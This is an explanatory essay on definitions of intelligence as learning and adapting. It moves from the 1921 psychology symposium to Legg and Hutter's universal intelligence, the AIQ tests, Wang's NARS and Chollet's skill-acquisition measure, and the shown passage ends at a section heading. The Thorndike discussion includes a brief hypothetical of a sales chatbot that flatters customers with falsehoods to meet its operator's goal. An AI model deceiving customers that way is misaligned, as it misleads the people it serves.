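# Defining intelligence as learning from data and adapting to an environment, and what that definition can show about AI

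## What does it mean to define intelligence as learning and adapting?

Psychologists have never settled on one definition of intelligence, but one family of definitions has stayed popular for a century. These definitions describe intelligence as the ability to learn from experience and adapt to an environment. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the idea, often replacing "experience" with "data". Engineers also use the word "learning" for the process that produces today's AI systems. Whether these systems are intelligent under the definition depends on what "learn" and "adapt" mean, which the definitions mostly leave unspecified.

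### The informal definitions

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium in which psychologists described what intelligence is and how to measure it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes Walter Dearborn's definition as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Stephen Colvin wrote in *Intelligence and Its Measurement* that a person has intelligence so far as he "has learned, or can learn to adjust himself to his environment". Rudolf Pintner described intelligence as a person's ability "to adapt himself adequately to relatively new situations in life", without mentioning learning.

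Colvin defined intelligence as the capacity to learn to adjust to an environment. He included learning because adaptation alone would be too broad, since ants, bees and wasps fit their surroundings almost entirely by instinct. The German psychologist William Stern had proposed defining intelligence as adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. This seemed too narrow to Colvin because the stress on problems gives too little weight to animals that learn only by trial and error.

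Learning and adapting were still important in a similar symposium that Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman held 65 years later, as Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities*. The new emphasis was on metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. A task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) also included both learning and adapting. In *Intelligence*, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1996) wrote for the task force that people differ in their ability "to adapt effectively to the environment, to learn from experience", and also in understanding complex ideas, reasoning and overcoming obstacles by thought. Legg and Hutter list this sentence as the APA's definition, though strictly it describes how people vary. The task force added that no concept of intelligence is universally accepted, and that two dozen theorists who were asked to define it gave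 two dozen somewhat different definitions.

The management scholars Kaplan and Haenlein (2019) offer a version for machines. *Siri, Siri, in my hand* defines AI by three abilities: a system must make correct sense of data from outside, learn from them, and apply what it has learned to reach particular goals "through flexible adaptation". In an introduction to a journal's special issue on AI, Haenlein and Kaplan class IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an expert system, meaning a collection of if-then rules. Expert systems do not learn from data and adapt flexibly, so on this definition they are not true AI. Few computer scientists would agree, since chess programs have counted as AI from the field's early days.

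Legg and Hutter, both AI researchers, collected about 70 definitions, roughly half of them from psychologists and the rest from reference works, professional groups and AI researchers. Many don't mention learning. Lewis Terman, another contributor to the 1921 symposium, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. Other definitions are mostly about learning, such as the AI researcher Roger Schank's view that intelligence means getting better over time. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They define intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They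 treat learning and adapting as implicit in this definition, because an agent needs both to succeed widely, but the definition measures success and treats learning as a means to it. Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed the definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*, and the AI researcher François Chollet later built a rival measure based on how efficiently a system learns.

### Four things left to fill in

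None of the informal definitions is specific enough to determine whether an unfamiliar system is intelligent. That requires knowing what the system learns from, what changes inside it when it learns, which environment it must adapt to, and what counts as success there. Dearborn's definition offers only the word "experience" on the first point and "profit" on the last. Kaplan and Haenlein are more specific, saying that the system learns from external data and has goals to reach, but they do not specify whose goals, or what has to change in the system.

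A level of skill is poor evidence of learning ability until we know how much teaching went into it. Colvin argued that the vocabulary and arithmetic tests of his day measured learning ability indirectly, through what a child had already learned, and were valid only if the children had "a common opportunity to learn" the material. He thought that pupils with the same schooling came close enough. Neisser and colleagues describe a study by Robert Serpell in which the children did not meet this condition. Zambian and English children copied patterns in several materials. The Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to, and the English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did equally well with clay. A tester who used only pencil and paper would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the Zambian children's ability.

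Pintner said more than the others about what changes inside the learner. He wrote that adapting easily implies breaking old habits and forming new ones easily, and he traced this to how modifiable the nervous system is. That explanation was enough for people, since nobody doubted that someone who had learned at school could go on learning afterwards. An AI system, however, may change permanently, change only for the length of one conversation, or stay the same until its makers replace it with a new version.

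"The environment" is no more definite, and whether someone has adapted depends on which environment is meant. Sternberg and a colleague studied villages in rural Kenya where many children have parasitic infections, and where knowing which herbal medicines to take gives a child an adaptive advantage. Sternberg and Kaufman remark that the same knowledge would be irrelevant in the West. Brazilian street children could do the sums their street trade required but had failed mathematics at school.

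The remaining question is what counts as success. The psychologist Ernst Meumann had objected that Stern's definition gives no clue for judging the value of different kinds of adaptation, and Terman repeated the objection with approval in the 1921 symposium. Meumann wanted to find out first what people need intelligence for in life, and only then to analyse the mental functions that meet those needs. Edward Thorndike of Columbia University offered a standard in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, where he defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Kaplan and Haenlein's standard is the achievement of goals, which can conflict with Thorndike's. A sales chatbot that flatters customers with falsehoods might reach its operator's goal every time but do badly by Thorndike's standard.

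### Models, weights and tests

Filling in these blanks for an AI system takes a few technical terms. A *model* is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, to turn an input into an output. A chatbot is built around a language model, which takes the text so far as input and outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. The chatbot uses these probabilities to build its answer one piece at a time.

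*Training* is the period in which a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn input into an answer. The computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with a target, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. If the example is a sentence about the capital of France and the model gives the word "Paris" a low probability, the adjustment makes "Paris" a little more likely. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. *Deployment* is the period after developers release the model, when people use it. A *frozen* model is one whose weights no longer change in use, though its answers still vary with what each user types. The model's *environment* is whatever it receives inputs from and acts on, including any reward it gets.

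Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Its designers fill in at least two of the blanks when they choose the environment and decide what counts as success. An *operational definition* goes further and identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it, as if temperature were simply what a certain thermometer reads. Psychology's standard example is Edwin Boring's claim in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is whatever intelligence tests measure. He could point to some regularities, such as that the differences between individuals stay roughly the same when the group takes a second test. Sternberg and Kaufman nonetheless call the definition empty and circular. It gives a tester no reason to think that a score has to do with learning, adapting or anything else outside the test.

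### Replacing a vague concept with a more exact one

Anyone who wants a definition more precise than Colvin's and with more content than Boring's has to choose the missing details and defend the choice. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described one way to defend it, as part of a procedure he called *explication*, which replaces a concept that is too vague for some purpose with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his four criteria for a good replacement, each a matter of degree. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies them to intelligence.

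*Similarity* to ordinary use means that the new concept should be usable in most of the cases where people used the old one. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but has nothing to do with intelligence. The match need not be close, however. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in biology.

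*Exactness* means that the rules for using the new concept are clear enough to connect it with other scientific concepts. "Warm" is vague, "warmer than" is more exact, and a temperature in degrees is more exact still. The informal definitions of intelligence are not very exact. For example, Chen observes that "learn well", a phrase from a dictionary entry, can mean different things for different individuals, especially when one is a person and the other an AI system.

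*Fruitfulness* is how well a concept supports general laws and links to established theories. For intelligence, one sign of fruitfulness would be that a measure of how well someone learns one kind of task predicts how they do on others. In 1921, Thorndike had already written that the value of a test score lies in its power to forecast performance on other intellectual tasks. *Simplicity* comes last and is used to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three criteria.

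These criteria conflict, because each blank that someone fills in makes the definition more exact but also rules out some ordinary uses of the word. Carnap accepted this loss. He thought a replacement could be more or less satisfactory for a purpose, but never the correct one. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace the concept is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary words are vague, and disappear once the words are clear. Strawson's objection has some force for AI. A person who asks whether a chatbot is intelligent usually has the ordinary word in mind, perhaps because they wonder whether to trust it with unfamiliar work. Proof that it meets an exact definition will help them only if the definition keeps enough of what they meant.

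Scholars had long disagreed about what probability is, and Carnap concluded that they were using one word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. "Intelligence" may well cover two concepts too. Colvin's formula covers a person who "has learned, or can learn", and another psychologist writing in 1921, V. A. C. Henmon, defined intelligence as both the capacity for knowledge and knowledge possessed. Among schoolchildren with the same teaching, the two go together closely enough that a test of one can stand in for the other. The two may separate in a frozen model, which may have learned a great deal in training but whose weights will not change again. Chen treats adaptation to an environment and efficiency in learning as two different definitions, and prefers another, based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from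 the predictions.

### From learning to general intelligence

The argument that leads from the definition to a claim about today's chatbots has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn from data or experience and to adapt to an environment.
2. A chatbot learns from data and adapts to its environment.
3. So a chatbot is intelligent.
4. So a chatbot is generally intelligent.

The definition in step 1 needs the kind of defence Carnap described, which shows that a definition serves its purpose better than the alternatives. It also has to make learning and adapting sufficient for intelligence. The APA's sentence doesn't support that claim, because learning and adapting are only two of the five abilities it lists, and a system might have those two and be unable to reason.

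Step 2 is a factual claim, so it needs evidence from how developers train chatbots and what happens when people use them. "Learns" might mean that training adjusts a model's weights, or that the model uses something a user has just typed. "Its environment" might mean a collection of text, the people who rate its answers, or the situation of the user who asks for help.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if the words keep the same meaning throughout. If the definition concerns new situations, as Pintner's does, but the evidence for step 2 concerns what happened in training, the inference fails, even if each premise is true in its own sense. These definitions also treat intelligence as something an individual can have more or less of, so without further measurement, step 3 can show at most that a chatbot has some intelligence.

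Step 4 introduces the word "general", which nothing in the earlier steps supports. General intelligence can mean competence across a wide range of tasks, or a single capacity that is supposed to produce that competence. Psychologists who believe in a single capacity start from the observation that people who score high on one kind of test tend to score above average on others. Psychologists disagree about what underlies this pattern, and Neisser and colleagues list proposals that range from a mere statistical regularity to a kind of mental energy. Thorndike thought it contradicted what psychologists knew to infer from a test score that one general power lies behind every intellectual task. All of this evidence comes from people. Calling a chatbot generally intelligent in the sense of breadth requires results from many kinds of task, and crediting it with a single underlying capacity also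 requires evidence that those results have a common source.

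## Can intelligence be measured as success across many environments?

Legg and Hutter's *universal intelligence* is a formula that gives a single score to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program. The score is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The formula supplies three of the four details missing from the informal definitions: the agent learns from the observations and rewards it receives, the environments are all the computable ones, and success is reward. Legg and Hutter deliberately don't specify the fourth, which is what changes inside the agent.

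### From learning and adapting to achieving goals

Legg and Hutter started from ten informal definitions, including those of Dearborn, Pintner and Colvin. They argued that the emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance, since nobody needs to learn in a situation they already fully understand. Intelligence would then be the ability to cope with a range of situations the individual could not have foreseen. Dearborn's word "profit" also implies a goal. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

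Legg and Hutter therefore treat learning, reasoning and planning only as means to success. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and allow that other agents might achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack.

The psychologist H. Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", fits this approach less easily. A young child learns fast but can do little, so on Woodrow's view the child may be as intelligent as an adult. Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is about time scale. An agent may solve a hard problem at once only because it has experience, or eventually only because it has made many guesses, so they focus on how quickly it learns. Their formula accounts for this indirectly, because a slow learner misses out on reward while it is still learning.

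### Agent, environment and reward

In each cycle, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a player who keeps count of the results can do better.

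Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history. Rewards show the agent what the task is, because a tester can't explain it in words to every possible agent. Animal trainers similarly use food to show a dog what they want.

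*V* is the expected total reward that agent π earns in environment μ over all cycles. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per cycle from the start, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. *V* therefore lies between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own balance between early and late reward.

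### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

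To measure simplicity they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen *reference machine*. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of agent π, written Υ(π), is then

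Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ.

*K* measures the length of an environment's description, which may not reflect how difficult the environment is. An extremely complex environment could still give full reward whatever the agent does.

Learning matters here because the agent is not told which environment it is in. It can succeed in environments that call for different behaviour only by responding to what it observes. But the formula contains no term for learning, so two agents that act identically get the same score, even if one learns and the other looks up its actions in an enormous table.

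Legg and Hutter estimated how some agents would rank. An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher than either. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not try to rank humans, but they thought people might score no higher than some learning algorithms because the human brain is specialised for its own senses.

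### A worked example

Imagine there are only three environments, each with two buttons. The first rewards pressing the left button, the second rewards pressing the right, and the third rewards alternating between them. A fixed agent always presses left, so it earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others. A learner experiments until it finds what works. It loses some reward while experimenting, so it earns 0.6 in each environment. Suppose the environments' complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits on reference machine A, and 1, 3 and 3 bits on reference machine B.

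| Environment | Fixed agent's reward | Learner's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right button | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

On machine A, the fixed agent scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the learner scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525, so the learner is more intelligent. On machine B, the fixed agent scores 0.5 again, but the learner scores 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Neither agent has changed its behaviour. The order reverses only because describing the second environment takes one more bit on machine B.

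### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing machines alters *K* by at most the length of the translator. This constant hardly matters for very complex objects. But *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

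Hutter himself later helped show how serious this is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper constructs reference machines that put nearly all the weight on a trap, an environment that runs as normal while the agent follows some chosen policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The chosen policy then gets almost the highest possible score, even if that policy is to do nothing. Other machines put AIXI close to the bottom by giving most of the weight to an environment that punishes its first move. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

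One reply is that these machines are contrived and that a sensible tester would pick a simple, natural one. Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that the choice of machine can change agents' relative scores, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that his method has no solution. Testers could require a short translator to some standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard.

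Another reply is to let agents train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness (2011) argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score well on any reference machine. They accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, which include every agent that anyone can build. The reversal in the worked example could therefore happen in practice, so a ranking needs evidence that it holds when the reference machine changes.

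Even with the machine fixed, the weights may seem wrong. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because weights over an infinite list can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. The more practical worry is that the favoured environments may have little to do with the world people live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's driving system, which would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. But nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts without any knowledge of roads.

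### Computability, reward and cost

No algorithm can compute *K* for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no one can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who prefers Boring's operational definition. Still, every practical score is an estimate, and its accuracy needs separate evidence.

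Another objection is that reward represents goals poorly, because the physical world doesn't provide rewards. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of the world's state, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot. They could not just move reward inside the agent, since a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward all the time. They suggest that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, but for simplicity they treat that system as part of the environment.

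That does not deal with agents with other goals. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that seeks the least possible reward. Achieving the lowest score is exactly as hard as achieving the highest, so the twin is as capable as AIXI but scores lowest. The formula measures ability and the pursuit of reward together, so a low score alone can't show which is missing.

The formula also does not account for how much computation an agent uses. AIXI gets the highest score, although no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter think this is correct for a definition of intelligence, because a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Other researchers include limited resources in the definition.

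### Attempts to approximate the measure

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. The test generates random BF programs and uses each one as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of drawing a program, so a plain average over the sample gives short programs more weight, and the test doesn't have to compute *K*. Each program runs once with its original rewards and once with their signs reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

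Legg and Veness tested six simple agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked as they expected. The random agent was last, several versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, were in the middle, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, was first. MC-AIXI learned slowly and ranked lower in shorter runs. Small changes to the BF machine made little difference, but they tried no fundamentally different machine. The expected order was also their own judgement about agents of known design, so the result only modestly supports using the test on unfamiliar agents.

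Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments and got similar results for the simpler learning agents but different values for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original report, the number of available actions had some effect on the results. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, though sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two newer neural-network methods. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed greatly when training was short.

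*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a more awkward result from a test that included people. It used a simplified version of a universal test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed the year before. Two figures, Good and Evil, followed repeating paths through connected cells and left positive or negative rewards behind. Players moved between the cells and had to work out which figure was which. Twenty people from a university department averaged 0.237 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

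The conditions favoured Q-learning, since the researchers had tuned its settings on environments of this kind. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They mainly suspected the weighting towards simple environments, which leaves little room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. A measure that ranks university researchers level with Q-learning does badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use. This is a problem even if people really are unimpressive in abstract environments, which Legg and Hutter had thought possible and a defender of the formula could argue.

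Researchers have tested current chatbots only with a test related to the measure. In the original C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague devised in 1998, the task is to continue letter sequences of known complexity. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) replaced the minimal computer used in that test with a small language model. One sequence, for example, consists of the first letters of the chemical elements. Its difficulty depends on the hint with the fewest bits that lets the small model continue it correctly. A hint has more bits the less probable its words are according to the small model, and the difficulty measure also adds the logarithm of the number of pieces of text the model processes.

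With the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 sequences passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, including several of the strongest of 2026. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. Ten of the models also appear in an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and their scores on the sequences had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores in the index. The difficulty scale therefore seems to capture something that also affects performance on other tests.

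The choice of reference machine still affected the ranking. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated success rate fell to one third at a difficulty of 105 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94 bits. With Phi-4, another small model, the figures were 97 bits for Claude and 125 for Gemini, which reversed their order. Part of the reason may be that the two reference machines accepted different sets of sequences. Even so, anyone using the ranking to choose between the two chatbots would get a different answer depending on the reference machine, as in the worked example.

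### What a ranking of chatbots would require

To rank chatbots by universal intelligence, testers would first need environments that respond to what a chatbot does. Legg and Veness do not consider sequence problems a complete test of intelligence, because the agent's answers never change what comes next and the agent has no reason to explore. The environments would also have to be complex enough to distinguish between strong systems, and random BF programs may not be. The testers would then have to show that the ranking stays the same on several quite different reference machines, and publish the margin of error from sampling.

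They would also have to decide what counts as the agent. In the formula, the agent is a rule that can use the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so its score would depend partly on the *harness*, the software around a model in a test, which controls what it sees, remembers and can do. They would also have to set the length of each run, since MC-AIXI's rank changed with run length.

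Reward is another difficulty, because an ordinary chatbot does not receive a numerical reward while people use it. The tester would have to present the reward as text, and could either explain that the goal is to make the number as large as possible or leave the chatbot to discover this. A chatbot that ignored the number would get a low score however capable it was. Legg and Hutter noted the same problem in animal experiments, where it is hard to separate an animal's ability to solve a task from its ability to find out what the task is.

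Finally, the testers would need to decide how to treat earlier training. A chatbot's developers have trained it on a very large collection of text, which may describe many puzzles and games like those in the test. One chatbot might work out an environment from scratch while another recognised it from training. If they collected the same reward, they would get the same universal intelligence score.

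## Is intelligence the efficiency with which a system learns?

Universal intelligence doesn't distinguish learning a task from already knowing how to do it, and some researchers want a definition that does. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a way of coping with too little knowledge and too little time. By his definition, a program with fixed skills has no intelligence, however good those skills are. François Chollet defines intelligence as a ratio of the new skill a system gains to the knowledge and experience it needs to learn that skill.

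### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it has what it needs to run that procedure, mainly enough time. A pocket calculator has both when it multiplies two numbers, but a doctor facing unfamiliar symptoms and a full waiting room knows no perfect procedure for the diagnosis and is short of time.

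Wang expects an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to be open. A *finite* system has roughly constant speed and memory, as every physical machine does, but Wang also means that it must manage these limits itself. A system works in *real time* if new tasks can arrive at any moment and its answers lose value the longer they take. An *open* system accepts tasks on any subject in a form it can take in, and must respond sensibly even when a task is beyond its present skills or new information contradicts its beliefs. A delivery robot would meet all three conditions if a customer could interrupt its round, with other parcels waiting, to ask for help with a jammed gate that nobody had programmed it to open.

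A conventional program, by contrast, follows a predetermined algorithm that turns each valid input into an output, and the same input always leads to the same process and result. A sorting program can sort any valid list from the start, and it does not improve with practice. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. He thinks instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, while intelligence has the advantage in an environment that changes, but not too fast. Neither works in a completely unpredictable one.

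Adaptation here must happen within one system's lifetime and depend on that system's own experience, which excludes evolution. It is an attempt and need not succeed. Someone who starts carrying an umbrella after a week of rain has adapted, even if the next week is dry. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, measure only success. Wang also rejects their view that a definition should ignore resources. Every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and people do not usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, which is basically what AIXI does.

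Wang designed a program called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) around this definition. Its rules for drawing inferences and managing its time are built in, but it acquires its beliefs, goals and skills mostly from experience and can revise them at any point. Each belief has a value showing how strongly the evidence so far supports it. NARS divides its time among many tasks according to their priority and cannot follow any of them to its logical end. Because its beliefs and priorities keep changing, it may handle the same question differently the second time. A new copy of NARS can solve very little, and Wang advises against using it for any job that already has an efficient program.

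### Objections to Wang's definition

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on the definition in 2020. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree that coping with insufficient knowledge is a key marker of intelligence, but they want success at tasks to count for more. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that the definition might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees come close in navigation because they use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something very difficult but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer of brilliant symphonies who cannot reliably find food or clothes.

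The bee is a doubtful example because Wang's definition excludes whatever evolution supplied, and Colvin had used bees in 1921 to illustrate adaptation by instinct. Wang had also written that insufficiency describes a system's overall situation, not every task. Crosby and Shevlin reply that one can imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain. If that expert learned what it knows, it must have adapted earlier, so the dispute is about whether it still counts as intelligent when it has nothing left to learn. The composer fits Wang's definition better than it first appears to, because no known procedure produces a great new symphony. The composer therefore works with insufficient knowledge, though only in music.

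Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reports Daniel Schlegel's remark that without the word "capacity", Wang's definition would imply that an action stops being intelligent once the system understands it well enough to stop adapting. Under the definition as written, a pianist playing a piece she has mastered is still intelligent, because she could learn another.

Rapaport also thinks that Wang contrasts intelligence with computation too sharply. AI programs have long used heuristics, which Rapaport defines as algorithms whose solution to one problem is good enough as a solution to another. A route planner that returns a fairly short route, because finding the shortest would take too long, still follows a fixed procedure. Wang accepts that NARS runs on algorithms too, but claims that it has no algorithm for a whole type of problem, because it puts together a new sequence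 of steps for each case. So the contrast depends on whether one describes the individual steps or the way the system solves problems, and it is less fundamental than Wang suggests.

Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's proposal as "a" definition of AI but not as "the" definition. Wang himself wrote in 2019 that no working definition of AI is correct, though some are better than others. Stone adds that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to know what "insufficient" and "adapt" mean, which counts against the definition's exactness. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls the definition highly compact, and his title extends it with a condition on how the adaptation is constrained.

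### Measuring the rate of learning

Crosby and Shevlin wanted the definition to include task success, but Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, measures skill and intelligence separately. Skill, S(t), is a system's ability to solve problems at time t. The rate at which that skill is changing, S′(t), is closer to what people mean by intelligence. A conventional program's skill is constant, so its S′(t) is zero. In most current machine learning, skill rises during training and then levels off, so S′(t) falls to zero. Wang expects S′(t) to stay roughly constant in NARS, because its mechanism for adapting does not depend much on what the system has experienced.

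This explains why a test of skill can work for people and fail for computers. People start life with fairly similar abilities, so someone who can do more at a given age has probably learned faster. Computers have no common starting point, so a program that scores 80 today may have scored 80 when its developers finished it, or 20 last week. Wang therefore recommends *dynamic testing*, which measures how much a score rises over a period.

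He adds that IQ was originally a measure of this kind, because psychologists divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. But that quotient gives the average rate of learning since birth, not the current rate. A child who learned quickly until age eight and then stopped would still have a high quotient at nine.

A system's rate of learning also depends on whether it is measured against time, as in Wang's definition, or against experience, as in Chollet's. A program that plays a thousand games an hour may improve more in a day than a child who plays two games, while learning much less from each game.

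### Chollet's formula

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it in other ways. They can write the solution into the program or supply practically unlimited training data. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests based on his ideas, describes this as a way to "buy" skill. Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, and four terms make the definition more exact:

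- *Scope* is the set of tasks on which the system's learning counts. A system may be intelligent over board games and not over conversation.
- *Priors* are whatever the system has at the start that helps with a task, such as a rule its developers wrote in or a baby's innate sense that the world contains separate objects.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. Data that tell it nothing new do not count.
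- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the task remains unsolved for someone who has solved the practice material. It is low if the test repeats the practice and high if the test calls for something new.

The mathematics again uses *K*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill at a task. K(Sol | X) is the number of further bits needed to write Sol for a computer that already has X, just as a recipe can be shorter for a cook who already has the sauce. If I₀ is the system's initial state, the priors are

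P = [K(Sol) − K(Sol | I₀)] / K(Sol).

This is the share of the solution that the system has from the start. Experience adds up the new information at each step, where Iₜ is the system's state at step t and dₜ is the data it receives then:

E = Σ [K(Sol | Iₜ) − K(Sol | Iₜ, dₜ)] / K(Sol), summed over all the steps.

Generalisation difficulty uses Train, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material:

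GD = K(Sol | Train, I₀) / K(Sol).

Chollet describes this in words as the share of the solution that the practice program explains, but the formula gives the share that it leaves unexplained. The system's intelligence is then

Intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

Here θ is the level of skill the system reaches, and ω is the value the measurer puts on that skill at that task. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that would learn the task only from an unlikely curriculum gets little credit for it.

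If developers write the whole solution to a task into a program, the program doesn't have to generalise, so the generalisation difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the program's score. The same happens if the practice material covers everything in the test. A lookup table of correct moves would therefore score zero on Chollet's measure, though it could get a high universal intelligence score.

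### Ten games or a thousand

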